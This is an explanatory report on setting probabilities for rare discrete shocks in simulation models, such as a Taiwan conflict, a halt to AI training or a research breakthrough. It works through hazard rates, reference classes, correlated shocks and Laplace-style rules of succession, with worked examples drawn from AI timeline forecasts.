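# Setting probabilities for discrete shocks in simulation models without historical data, with applications to AI forecasts

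## What is a discrete shock, and why may there be no data on it?

A simulation model is a set of equations that a computer steps forward in time from a known starting point. Economists use such models to study growth and inflation, engineers use them to study accidents, and in recent years a few research groups have used them to estimate when AI systems will reach particular levels of ability. Most of these AI forecasting models extend a trend. A discrete shock is an event that would break the trend, such as a war that cuts off the supply of computer chips. It either happens or doesn't in a given period, and if it does, the model's path changes abruptly. To include such an event, a modeller has to give it a probability, but for many of the events that would matter most, there are no past cases to count.

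### How a simulation produces a date

AI forecasters usually try to predict when AI will reach a milestone, a defined level of capability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses one called Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. In August 2026 the group published a model of the arrival date that is simple enough to calculate by hand. It starts from the present coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, put this at 2. He guessed that the gain over unaided work (uplift minus one) doubles every 5 months and that the milestone arrives at an uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives an arrival date in the spring of 2028.

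Nobody knows these inputs well. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for the present uplift is 1.04, and starting from that value, the same calculation gives a date of spring 2030. Surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic, after the group's correction, suggest a doubling time closer to 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027.

A Monte Carlo simulation deals with this by repeating the calculation thousands of times. Before each calculation, the computer draws a value for every uncertain input from a probability distribution chosen by the modeller, so likelier values come up more often. A distribution that the modeller holds before seeing the relevant data is called a prior. Each pass through the model, with one draw of each input, is called a run and produces one simulated future with one arrival date. The dates from all the runs form a distribution. If half of them fall before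 2032, the model's median is 2032. The model's probability of arrival before 2030 is the share of dates that fall before that year.

Thomas Kwa's model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) applies the method to a fuller set of equations to estimate when AI will do 99% of the work of AI research and development. (METR is an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.) Kwa gives his uncertain parameters triangular distributions, in which the probability peaks at a central value and falls in a straight line to zero on either side. For example, his range for the share of research tasks that AI could already automate in January 2026 is a quarter to a half. He calls his ranges "basically educated guesses". The median date is 2032, and most of the 40 runs he plots reach 99% by the early to mid 2030s.

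Most models of this kind include two quantities, compute and time horizon. Compute is the computing power that companies use to train AI systems and run experiments. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. For example, a system with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In its earlier model, set out in *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025), the AI Futures Project predicts the date of Automated Coder by extrapolating METR's measurements of time horizon. Ramez Naam disputes the measure in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons there.

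### What the runs leave out

Kwa's runs differ from one another by several years, but they all use the same compute, which he enters as a fixed series. It grows by a factor of 2.6 each year until 2029, or nearly eighteenfold over three years, and more slowly after that. No run therefore includes a halt in the supply of chips.

Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall or is deliberately slowed". In his model, a date after 2036 requires both automation that responds slowly to better AI and steeply diminishing returns to software research. The model's probability of a later date does not include the chance of a war or a legal ban. These fall under the exception in his conclusion, to which he does not assign a probability.

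Slightly widening the model's ranges is a poor way to allow for discrete shocks. Ordinary variation makes the path somewhat steeper or flatter in every run, whereas a discrete shock has no effect in most runs and a large effect in the rest. For example, a shock might have a 10% chance of delaying a milestone by two years. If a modeller spreads that delay evenly across all runs, every run is 2.4 months late. The average delay is right, but no run includes the two-year delay, which is presumably what the reader of the forecast wanted to know about.

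So the shock has to enter as an event, and the modeller has to specify four things about it:

1. what counts as the event
2. how likely it is per year
3. how large its effect is on the quantities in the model
4. how long the effect lasts

For the second of these, modellers use a hazard rate, the rate at which an event occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet occurred. An event with a steady 2% chance each year has an 18% chance of happening within ten years, slightly less than 20%, because each year's 2% applies only to the runs in which the event has not yet happened.

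The rest of this report uses three examples. The first is a conflict over Taiwan that interrupts chip supply. Factories on the island make most of the world's most advanced chips. An invasion would clearly count, but a month's blockade or a week of missile tests that closes the shipping lanes might not, and each has its own probability. The modeller also has to estimate the size of the effect. Chips already in data centres outside Taiwan would keep running, so the conflict would stop compute from growing but wouldn't reduce it to zero. If growth in Kwa's series stopped for one year out of three, compute would end the period at just under 7 times its starting level instead of nearly 18 times. A conflict that destroyed the factories would hold growth down for much longer than a year.

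A government halt to AI training is hard to model mostly because it is hard to define. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in the United States Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One would require approval before any advanced model is released, but a company barred from releasing a model could still train the next one. Pauses can also happen without a government order. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic postponed the main training stage of its next flagship model by at least six weeks while continuing smaller-scale research. If a modeller counts pauses like this one, the event does happen and has a modest effect, whereas a binding international ban has never happened and would have an enormous effect. A probability is meaningless until the event is defined,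 and two forecasters who disagree about "a pause" may have different events in mind.

Forecasters can also exclude the halt by assumption. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. The same condition applies to the group's later claim, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will likely arrive in 2027.

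The remaining example, a research breakthrough, shortens the path. In the *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update*, Kokotajlo wonders whether to treat new paradigms "as a % chance per year of changing the slope", which would make them discrete shocks as defined here. Breakthroughs are also hard to define as shocks, because past ones helped produce the trend that the model extends. Only a breakthrough much larger than past ones should count as a break in that trend.

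### Choosing the past cases

Modellers can set the hazard rate for some shocks by counting past occurrences. The United States has had about a dozen recessions since 1948, or one every six or seven years, and a modeller can start from that figure when adding recessions to a simulation. This works because past recessions form a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the event that their frequency can serve as its probability.

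Any event belongs to many such classes, though, and they can imply different probabilities, which is known as the reference class problem. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the classic response in 1949, which is to use the narrowest class for which adequate statistics exist. *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 2013) illustrates the rule with a baseball game. The New York Mets are about to play at home, with Dwight Gooden pitching and Keith Hernandez batting. Someone who knows how often the Mets win at home, and how often they win at home with Gooden pitching, should use the second figure because it reflects more about this particular game. Adding Hernandez would narrow the class further, but there may have been only one earlier home game with both men, or none, which is too few for an adequate statistic.

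Reichenbach's rule fails if it is taken to its limit, because the narrowest possible class contains only the event in question. The frequency in that class is either zero or one, and the forecaster is trying to find out which. The word "adequate" in the rule prevents this, but it leaves the modeller to judge how many cases are enough.

The rule also fails when two classes overlap and neither is narrower than the other. Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, asks how likely a particular dachshund is to live twelve years. Suppose that dachshunds are both small-breed dogs and boarhounds, that 60% of small-breed dogs and 40% of boarhounds live that long, and that there are no figures for dachshunds. The rule doesn't determine which percentage to use. Reichenbach advised making no judgement in such a case, but Thorn thinks it reasonable to conclude at least that the probability lies between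 0.4 and 0.6.

China has never tried to take Taiwan while the world's AI industry depended on the island's factories, so a modeller who wants past cases must use a broader class of events, and there is more than one to choose from. One is territorial disputes between neighbours, which have turned into wars fairly often. Another is confrontations between nuclear-armed powers, which applies if the United States would defend the island. Such powers have fought border clashes but never a full-scale war. The two classes overlap, but neither contains the other. The first suggests a substantial hazard rate and the second a very low one.

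Kyburg (2013), in *Objective Probability*, offers a partial solution by letting frequencies be intervals. A class with no cases then has the interval from 0 to 1, which is consistent with any other interval, so a better-documented wider class can supply the probability. This helps much less with overlapping classes. If two classes give, say, 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.7, and neither contains the other, Loui notes that neither is usable under Kyburg's rules and a third is needed. The result is usually a vaguer interval. That interval may reflect the evidence accurately, but a simulation cannot draw an event from it until somebody decides how to weight the values inside.

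The frequency of an international halt to AI training is harder to estimate than that of the Taiwan war, because even the wider classes are hard to count. One can list technologies and activities that states have agreed to restrict, such as nuclear tests in the atmosphere or commercial whaling, but in a class made up only of successful restrictions the frequency of success is 100% by construction. Thorn describes the same kind of selection with Flint, who could be placed in a class of himself and every dachshund that died before the age of twelve. An unbiased class would also have to include every technology that governments might have restricted but did not, and no one has a list of those.

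Events with data differ only in degree from events without. Kyburg held that every event, even a coin toss, is unique but also belongs to kinds. Insurers work on that basis. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the insurance researcher Markus Gesmann said that Lloyd's of London insured its first car by treating it as a ship that navigated on land. He added that when commercial flights were new and no two airliners had yet collided, a simple model gave a chance of about 14% a year for a mid-air collision. Between 1955 and 2015 there were 11 collisions with more than 100 deaths each, or about 18% a year.

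That prediction was impressive, but it is one success that people remember, and a collision between aircraft is a fairly easy case. Flights are numerous and similar, and their operators are not trying to cause or prevent a collision for political ends. None of this is true of a treaty on AI. Even a long record can become outdated, as Gesmann said of insurers' weather data now that the climate is changing. There is progressively less relevant data for recessions, a Taiwan war and an international halt, so their probabilities depend increasingly on the modeller's choice of comparison.

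### Chance and ignorance

A figure such as "5% a year" involves two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance, which risk analysts call aleatory uncertainty. Even if everyone knew the hazard rate exactly, nobody could predict the year in which the event would happen. The second is ignorance of the rate itself, which they call epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose one modeller is sure that a government halt has a 5% chance of happening each year. Her colleague thinks a halt is equally likely to be politically impossible or to have a 10% chance each year. Both estimate a 5% chance for the coming year, but over ten years she estimates 40% and he estimates 33%, because he allows for a halt being impossible. If ten years pass without a halt, she still estimates 5% for the eleventh year, while he lowers his estimate to 2.6% because he now thinks a halt is more likely to be impossible.

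The colleague's simulation should draw the rate once at the start of each run, then use that rate to draw whether the halt occurs in each year. If it drew a new rate every year, his forecast would match hers, and the results would no longer reflect his doubt about the rate. Running the simulation a million times instead of a thousand gives a more precise estimate of a prior's consequences, but it doesn't improve the prior.

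In AI forecasting, more of the uncertainty often comes from ignorance than from chance. One parameter in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model governs whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, and by Kwa's account in the METR note, it could move the date of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That 21-year gap comes from a fact nobody has established, not from a random event. Evidence can close such a gap quickly. In August 2026, even under the group's most aggressive model-based distribution, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would have sped up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. Then METR estimated how fast Anthropic was moving, and Lifland and colleagues worked out that the estimate implied a factor of about 1.7. No shock had occurred in those three months, and the forecasters moved their dates because they had learned something about the trend.

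## How does a shock enter a simulation?

A simulation that already produces arrival dates needs only a few more lines of code to include a shock. In each run, the computer goes through these steps:

1. Draw the shock's hazard rate from the modeller's distribution, along with the other uncertain inputs, and keep it for the whole run.
2. Move the model forward by one period and test for the shock. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the shock occurs if that number is smaller than the shock's probability for the period.
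3. If the shock occurs, apply its effect, for example by stopping the growth of compute for a year. If the shock can happen only once, stop testing for it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the run reaches the milestone, then record the date.

Simulating a rare shock takes many runs. A shock with a total probability of 1% occurs in about ten runs out of a thousand, which is too few to show how it changes the dates.

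The test in step 2 needs a probability, but the modeller has a rate. The conversion is:

p = 1 − exp(−λΔt)

Here λ (lambda) is the hazard rate, Δt is the length of the period in the unit of time used for λ, and p is the probability that the shock happens during the period if it hasn't happened already. The chance of getting through the period without a shock is exp(−λΔt), which means e (about 2.718) raised to the power −λΔt. If we divide the period into n short, equal slices, the chance of escaping the shock in one slice is about 1 − λΔt/n, and the product of all n chances approaches exp(−λΔt) as the slices get shorter.

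When the rate is low, the annual rate and the annual probability are nearly equal. A rate of 0.0408 a year gives a probability of 4% a year. A rate of 1 a year gives 63%, because an event that happens once a year on average will not happen in some years and will happen more than once in others.

The formula also works in reverse, as λ = −ln(1 − P)/t, where P is the probability over a longer time t. *Cost-Utility Analysis of Venous Thromboembolism Prophylaxis Strategies*, a simulation of patients after hip and knee replacements, uses this version to turn the two-year risks of complications into yearly ones. Simply dividing the probability by the number of years would understate the yearly risk. If an expert gives a shock a 40% chance over ten years, dividing gives 4% a year, which accumulates to only 34% over the decade, while the formula gives 5% a year.

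Models in which a run can move between several conditions, such as peace, blockade, war and recovery, need more than this one formula. In *A Procedure for Deriving Formulas to Convert Transition Rates to Probabilities*, Jones, Epstein and García-Mochón (2017) warn that the equivalent formulas can become extremely complicated with four or more conditions, and offer a way to break them into simpler pieces.

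### Three kinds of effect

Suppose that in one run AI capability, measured on some index, doubles every year and has to double six times to reach the milestone. It gets there after six years. A shock at the end of the second year could change this in three ways.

The simplest way to add a shock to a simulation is as a fixed delay. If the modeller sets the delay at two years, a milestone that would have arrived after six years arrives after eight. A fixed delay is easy to add to dates from someone else's model, because the modeller doesn't have to rerun that model. It is also crude, because a shock that strikes a week before the milestone delays it by the same two years as one that strikes at the start.

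When a shock slows growth, the delay depends on when the shock strikes. If it halves the growth rate for three years, the index doubles one and a half times in those years instead of three, and the milestone comes a year and a half late. If the same shock strikes at the end of the fifth year, only one doubling remains, and it takes two years instead of one, so the milestone comes a year late.

A downward jump in level removes some of the progress but does not change the growth rate. Halving the index means repeating one doubling, which takes a year in this run and two years in a run where the index doubles every two years. Slower runs therefore lose more time from the same proportional drop. An upward jump can represent a research breakthrough.

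A legal halt with a stated length is best modelled as a fixed delay, a chip blockade as slower growth, and the destruction of data centres as a drop in level. Estimating how much a loss of compute reduces AI progress requires a separate model.

Economists have formal versions of two of these effects. Merton (1976), in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, allowed share prices to jump because the standard Black-Scholes formula for pricing options assumes that they move along a continuous path. Models of this type are called jump-diffusion models, and in logarithms they take this form:

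d(ln X) = μ dt + σ dW + J dN

Over a very short time dt, the logarithm of the quantity X changes by the sum of its trend, μ dt, a small random fluctuation, σ dW, and a shock term, J dN. dN equals 1 with probability λ dt and 0 otherwise. J is the size of the jump in ln X, so setting J to −ln 2 halves X whenever a shock occurs.

Regime-switching models change the growth rate. Hamilton (2005), in *Regime-Switching Models*, applies them to economies whose behaviour breaks abruptly in a financial crisis or after a change in government policy. In a simple version, growth in period t is:

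g(t) = μ(s(t)) + σ ε(t)

The symbol s(t) stands for the current regime, say "normal" or "disrupted". Each regime has its own average growth rate μ, and σ ε(t) is ordinary noise. Song and Woźniak (2020) explain in *Markov Switching* that a table called the transition matrix gives the probability of each regime next period, which depends only on the current regime. If a normal year has a 4% chance of leading to a disrupted one, and a disrupted year has a 50% chance of leading back to normal, disruptions last two years on average. The length of each disruption varies, so the modeller doesn't have to fix it in advance.

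### A worked example

Suppose a model without shocks gives a milestone equal odds of arriving 1, 3, 6 or 13 years from now. The modeller adds a shock that has a 4% chance of happening each year, can happen at most once and delays the milestone by five years. The chance of avoiding the shock for n years is 0.96ⁿ, so the chance that it comes before a milestone n years away is 1 − 0.96ⁿ.

| Arrival without the shock | Chance that the shock comes first | Arrival with the shock | Chance of arrival within ten years |
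|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.0% | 6 years | 100% |
| 3 years | 11.5% | 8 years | 100% |
| 6 years | 21.7% | 11 years | 78.3% |
| 13 years | 41.2% | 18 years | 0% |

Averaged over the four dates, the shock comes before arrival in 19.6% of runs. The chance of arrival within ten years falls from 75% to 69.6%, entirely because of the six-year runs. With a five-year delay, arrival in the one-year and three-year runs is still within ten years, and the thirteen-year runs were already too late. The six-year runs make up a quarter of the total, and the delay pushes 21.7% of them past the deadline, which accounts for the fall of 5.4 percentage points.

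The average delay is just under one year. Adding it to every run would have left the ten-year figure at 75%, because the six-year runs would still arrive after about seven years.

### An uncertain rate

The example treats the 4% as known. Suppose the modeller instead thinks the shock is equally likely to be impossible or to have an 8% chance each year. The average is still 4%, but the chance of a shock within 13 years falls from 41.2% to 33.1%. The shock never happens in half the runs, and in the other half it has a 66.2% chance of happening by year 13. The overall chance falls because 66.2% is well below twice 41.2%.

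The general reason is Jensen's inequality. The chance of escaping for n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the yearly probability. Plotted against p, this is a curve that sags below the straight line joining any two of its points. The average of its heights at 0% and 8% therefore lies above its height at 4%. In symbols, with E standing for the average over the modeller's distribution:

E[(1 − p)ⁿ] ≥ (1 − E[p])ⁿ

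For the same average rate, uncertainty about the rate thus raises the chance of escape when n is more than one year, but doesn't change it when n is one year.

If the computer drew a new rate every year instead of once per run, this effect would disappear and the 13-year figure would go back to 41.2%. The mistake is easy to miss because the code would still contain a distribution for the rate. It also changes the results little over short periods. In the four-date example, drawing the rate correctly gives a 70.1% chance of arrival within ten years instead of 69.6%.

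Whether a simulation treats a shock's annual probability as known or uncertain makes a large difference over a century. In *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, David Johnston objects to a common way of extending expert forecasts of nuclear war. The experts had given a probability of around 1% for the next year, and commentators had turned this into more than 50% for the next hundred years by treating each year as another toss of the same biased coin. Johnston argues that anyone who does this claims to know the long-run frequency with complete certainty and would not revise it even after fifty years without a war.

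Johnston recommends an exchangeable model, in which the order of the years doesn't matter but what happens in some years is evidence about the others. Drawing an unknown rate once per run has this effect. In his deliberately high example, the risk starts at 5% a year. The coin-flip model gives a 0.6% chance of avoiding war for a century, while the exchangeable model, in which the rate can be revised, gives 17%. With inputs he considers more realistic, the chance of war within a century is 76% in the coin-flip model and 57% in the exchangeable one.

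The size of the correction depends on how widely the modeller spreads the possible rates, which Johnston's argument does not determine. The discussion under his post adds two limits. If a hundred-year forecast is based on far more than a hundred years of data, the rate is known well enough for the coin-flip calculation to work. Over long periods, the underlying risk also changes, which an exchangeable model doesn't allow for.

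Uncertainty about the rate also complicates the conversion from long periods to short ones. If the modeller with even odds on 0% and 8% reports only the 13-year figure of 33.1%, the formula converts it to 3.0% a year, although the modeller's actual probability for the coming year is 4%.

### Rates that depend on the run

With a constant hazard rate, a shock that has not yet happened is as likely in a year when AI can barely write software as in a year when AI runs a research laboratory. But the rate probably changes as AI becomes more capable. A government that sees a rival pulling ahead in AI may be more willing to risk a war to stop it, and legislators are more likely to halt training once AI systems have done something alarming. Greater capability could lower other risks, for instance if chip factories spread to more countries as demand grows.

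The modeller can make the shock's rate, λ, depend on the state of the run. In each period, the computer calculates λ from the current level of capability, converts it to a probability and tests whether the shock occurs.

In the four-date example, suppose the yearly probability of the shock is 10% in the last two years before the milestone is due and 2% in any earlier years, so that a one-year run has a single year at 10%. From the earliest date to the latest, the shock comes before the milestone in 10.0%, 20.6%, 25.3% and 35.1% of runs. Compared with a constant 4%, the overall share rises only a little, from 19.6% to 22.8%, but more of the risk falls on the fast runs. At the constant rate, a thirteen-year run is ten times as likely as a one-year run to meet the shock, because it lasts longer. With the changing rate, it is three and a half times as likely. A constant rate may therefore make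 the earliest dates in a forecast look safer than they are.

A modeller can't add a shock of this kind to a finished list of dates without knowing what happened during each run. The shock has to be inside the model, where a war that slows AI progress can also hold back the later rise in the risk of a legal halt. *Markov Switching* (Song and Woźniak, 2021) describes a related extension of regime-switching models, called endogenous switching, which links the change of regime to the random variation in the series being modelled.

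A "step risk" comes with a particular transition, such as the first deployment of a new kind of system, while a "state risk" accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. A participant in the discussion of Johnston's post notes that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, mostly because of AI. The participant calls this a step risk and thinks it would be wrong to extend it to later centuries. A simulation should test for a step risk once, when the run reaches the transition. Dividing it into yearly probabilities would give slow runs more risk than fast ones for no good reason.

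A forecast can also change the rate it estimates. *Sequential Refined Partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment* (2018), which deals with terrorism insurance, reports this objection to ordinary risk analysis. Attackers may choose a target based on what they think the defenders expect, so that the target the defenders rated most likely is no longer the one in danger. Similarly, governments planning for a Taiwan war could change its probability.

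### Shocks with a common cause

Most forecasts need more than one shock, and the shocks are seldom independent. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) calls two quantities independent for a person if learning about one wouldn't change that person's beliefs about the other. Someone who learned that a war had cut off the supply of chips from Taiwan would surely change their probability that governments take control of AI training.

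Suppose there is a 20% chance of a severe crisis between the United States and China in the next ten years. If it happens, a chip cut-off and a government halt to training each have a 50% chance of happening. If it doesn't, each has a 5% chance. Overall, each shock has a 14% chance. If the crisis is the only link between the two shocks, the chance that both happen is 5.2%, almost all of it from futures in which the crisis occurs. Multiplying 14% by 14% would give only 2.0%.

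Multiplication also understates the chance that neither shock happens, giving 74.0% instead of 77.2%. This error grows with the number of shocks. With five shocks of the same kind, multiplication gives a 47% chance of avoiding them all, while the correct figure is 63%. A forecaster who treats related shocks as independent will underestimate both the chance that none happens and the chance of the worst combinations.

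The remedy in a simulation is to draw the crisis first, then draw each shock using its probability with or without the crisis. Werner and colleagues describe a practice in risk analysis of using a single "common-cause event" to represent causes that are too numerous to model separately. Professional models sometimes leave dependence out. According to *Sequential Refined Partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment*, a terrorism model from Risk Management Solutions, which supplies insurers, neglects the dependence between targets.

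### Asking experts about dependence

Multiplying the two probabilities is correct if the second is conditional on the first event. In the example, the chance of a chip cut-off is 14% and the chance of a halt given a cut-off is 37%, so the chance of both is 5.2%. An expert has to estimate the 37% because no records exist to calculate it from.

The obvious way to get a conditional probability is to ask people for it, but they find such questions hard. In an experiment that Werner and colleagues review, business students judged the relationships between pairs of quantities such as height and weight. Their conditional probabilities ranked fourth of six methods for accuracy and were among the worst for consistency. Asking for the probability that two things happen together was the least accurate method, and people tend to overestimate such probabilities. Several studies found that people did better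 when they stated a correlation, though other researchers considered that unreliable, and it requires some training in statistics. These results come from familiar quantities with known answers, so they are weak evidence of how well anyone can judge the link between a war and a ban on AI training.

Breaking the question into causes may help. One method in the review, which two researchers tried with actuaries, starts with a list of everything that could cause the first shock. The expert then estimates how likely each cause is to be responsible if that shock occurs, and how likely each cause is to lead to the second shock. Suppose an expert thinks that, if chips were cut off, there would be a 60% chance that the cause was war, a 30% chance that it was a trade dispute and a 10% chance that it was an earthquake. The expert also thinks that these causes would lead to a halt in AI training with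 probabilities of 50%, 10% and 2%. Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives a 33% chance of a halt given a cut-off. The actuaries reportedly found the questions easy.

If several causes can produce the same shock, asking an expert about every combination soon becomes unmanageable, since ten causes that may each be present or absent form 1,024 combinations. A "noisy-OR" model assumes that each cause acts independently, so the expert only has to say how likely the shock is when one cause is present and all the others are absent. With a background probability for causes outside the model, that makes eleven answers. Zagorecki and Druzdzel, whose experiment Werner and colleagues also describe, let people play with a simulation in which three made-up causes produced anti-gravity in an unknown rock. Noisy-OR questions with a background probability then gave the most accurate estimates,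 and asking for the conditional probabilities directly gave the least accurate. However, the artificial rock may have suited the method. A war and an election could together affect AI policy in a way that neither would alone, and the noisy-OR assumption rules that out.

Experts can also describe the dependence between two shocks in words. A method for estimating human error converts a verbal level of dependence into a conditional probability with the formula P(B|A) = (1 + K × P(B))/(K + 1), where K is 1 for high dependence, 6 for medium and 19 for low. If the overall chance of a halt is 14%, its chance given a chip cut-off is 57% with high dependence, 26% with medium and 18% with low. The method is quick and always gives a valid probability, but the values of K are a convention.

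Whatever the wording, the separate probabilities have to be estimated first, because they limit the conditional one. If a halt has a 10% chance and a cut-off has a 20% chance, the chance of a halt given a cut-off can't exceed 50%. In the terrorism study, sixteen experts first estimated the number of attacks in 2017 in Central Asia and in Western Europe. One of them, or a similar specialist, then judged the dependence between the regions.

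To prepare, that specialist asked what events might cause a very violent year in Central Asia, and then what the same events would do in Western Europe.

Even so, two of the answers printed in the 2018 manuscript contradict each other. It gives a 2.5% chance of more than 197 attacks in Western Europe and a 4% chance of more than 225, both conditional on more than 199 attacks in Central Asia. The second chance can't be higher, because any year with more than 225 attacks also has more than 197. The method is supposed to prevent such contradictions by showing the expert which answers are feasible. A modeller who elicits dependence should run the same check on the final numbers before using them in the simulation.

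## What probability suits an event that has never happened?

If a shock has never happened, its observed frequency is zero, and a simulation that uses zero as the hazard rate will never include it. But a few decades without a war don't show that a war can't happen. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to estimate a probability above zero from such a record. His best-known example was the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far.

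### Laplace's rule and its relatives

Divide the record into n trials, say years, and suppose that the shock has the same unknown probability p in each of them. Laplace's prior for p is uniform, which means that all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Averaging (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of n years without a shock, over the uniform prior gives:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

By the same calculation, the chance of n + m quiet years is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that the next m years are quiet if the first n were, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one shock in the next m years is therefore:

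m/(n + m + 1)

For the next year alone, the probability is 1/(n + 2). The modeller would get the same result by adding two imaginary trials to the record, one with a shock and one without. Each further quiet year lowers the estimate, so Laplace's rule is an exchangeable model of the kind that Johnston recommends for nuclear war.

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior with more weight near 0 and 1. In *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2009) credit his 1939 book with the general principle of deriving a prior from the Fisher information, a measure of how much an observation can be expected to reveal about an unknown quantity. For a trial with two outcomes, the resulting prior is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). This prior is attractive because a modeller who works with odds instead of probabilities will reach the same answer. Using it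 is equivalent to adding half a shock and half a quiet trial to the record, so after n quiet trials the probability of a shock in the next trial is 0.5/(n + 1), about half of Laplace's figure.

Wars don't arrive in yearly trials, so a modeller may prefer to work directly with the hazard rate, λ. In the gamma-Poisson model, λ is constant but unknown, and its prior is a gamma distribution, with density proportional to λᵃ⁻¹e^(−bλ). Multiplying the prior by e^(−λT), the chance of T quiet years, gives another gamma distribution, with b + T in place of b. The chance of at least one shock in the next t years is then:

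1 − ((b + T)/(b + T + t))ᵃ

Here a is like a count of imaginary shocks and b is like a count of imaginary years of observation. Setting a to 1 and b to 0 gives t/(T + t), which is almost the same as Laplace's rule when the record is long. Setting a to 0.5 gives almost the same answer as Jeffreys's prior. The gamma-Poisson model suits simulations because it produces a distribution for λ instead of a single figure.

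Sometimes a modeller only needs an upper bound on a shock's probability. If the yearly probability is p, the chance of n years without the shock is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% when p exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Every smaller value of p, including zero, fits the record better, so 3/n would be a poor choice for the rate itself. It is more useful for checking whether someone's estimate is compatible with the record.

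### Forty-four years across the Taiwan Strait

China stopped its regular shelling of Kinmen, an island held by Taiwan, at the beginning of 1979. The next 44 years, up to 2023, passed without open fighting across the Taiwan Strait. Laplace's rule gives a 1/46 chance (2.2%) of fighting in the next year and a 15/60 chance (25%) in the next 15 years. Forecasters have put the chance of a Taiwan conflict within 15 years at 36%. Jeffreys's prior gives 1.1% for the next year, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6.8% a year.

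Suppose another modeller thinks the years before 2021 are irrelevant, because Taiwan's chip factories did not yet matter so much to the rivalry between the United States and China. She starts the count in 2021, so her record has two years without the event.

| Method | Next year, counting from 1979 | Next 15 years, counting from 1979 | Next year, counting from 2021 | Next 15 years, counting from 2021 |
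|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 2.2% | 25% | 25% | 83% |
| Jeffreys | 1.1% | 14% | 16.7% | 64% |
| Gamma-Poisson (a = 1, b = 0) | 2.2% | 25% | 33% | 88% |

The two modellers agree about every event since 1979, but moving the start of the count so that it covers only two years without war raises Laplace's figure for the next year more than elevenfold and Jeffreys's fifteenfold. With so little data, the result depends mostly on the prior. Laplace's rule begins with a 50% chance of war in the first year, and two years of peace lower that only to 25%.

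The second modeller may well be right that the old record is a poor guide. But discarding it leaves her with less information about the risk, which is why Laplace's rule gives an 83% chance of war within 15 years. Choosing a start date is a form of the reference class problem, and no formula for the prior determines which date to use.

### What is wrong with Laplace's rule

Laplace's admirers noticed early on that his rule gives strange answers over long periods. Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, pointed out in 1847 that if 100 cases have all followed a pattern and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest following it. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) recounts that he defended the calculation but said it gave only a minimum probability that the pattern would continue, because people usually have other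 reasons to expect it to. For a shock, where the pattern is that nothing happens, this would make Laplace's figure a maximum. However, other knowledge can also raise the probability of a shock, as a military build-up would for Taiwan.

Jeffreys objected that the rule gives zero probability to a general law. As m grows, m/(n + m + 1) approaches 1, so a modeller who uses the rule is certain that the shock will happen eventually, however long the record without one. Jeffreys wrote that the rule's low confidence in such cases "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". The modeller can fix this by giving some separate prior probability to the shock being impossible.

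The British scientist J. B. S. Haldane published the first specific rule of this kind in 1932. He gave a 50% prior probability to the general law, which here is that the shock is impossible, and spread the other 50% uniformly, as Laplace had. After n years without a shock, the probability that the shock is possible falls to 1/(n + 2). If it is possible, Laplace's rule applies, so the overall chance of a shock in the next year is 1/(n + 2)². For Taiwan, that is 0.05% for the next year and 0.5% for the next 15.

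Giving even a 10% prior probability to the event being impossible would cut Laplace's estimate from 2.2% to 0.4%. The effect is this large because the uniform prior implied a 98% chance of fighting at some point in the 44 years, so if impossibility is the only alternative, a record without fighting looks like strong evidence for it. No one seriously thinks a war over Taiwan is impossible, so Haldane's rule is a bad choice there, but it makes more sense for a breakthrough that may not be technically achievable.

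Statisticians also use Haldane's name for a different prior, which adds no imaginary trials to the record. If no shock has happened, this prior doesn't produce a usable distribution, and using the observed frequency makes the probability zero again. According to Robert and colleagues, Jeffreys rejected this prior because he wanted a consistent theory.

Another complaint, made in *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession*, is that a uniform prior makes a value of p between 0 and 0.0001 no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many processes rarely succeed. This matters for rare shocks, whose probabilities are small. The rule also treats every trial alike, and *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* includes the objection that improving technology should make some events more likely over time.

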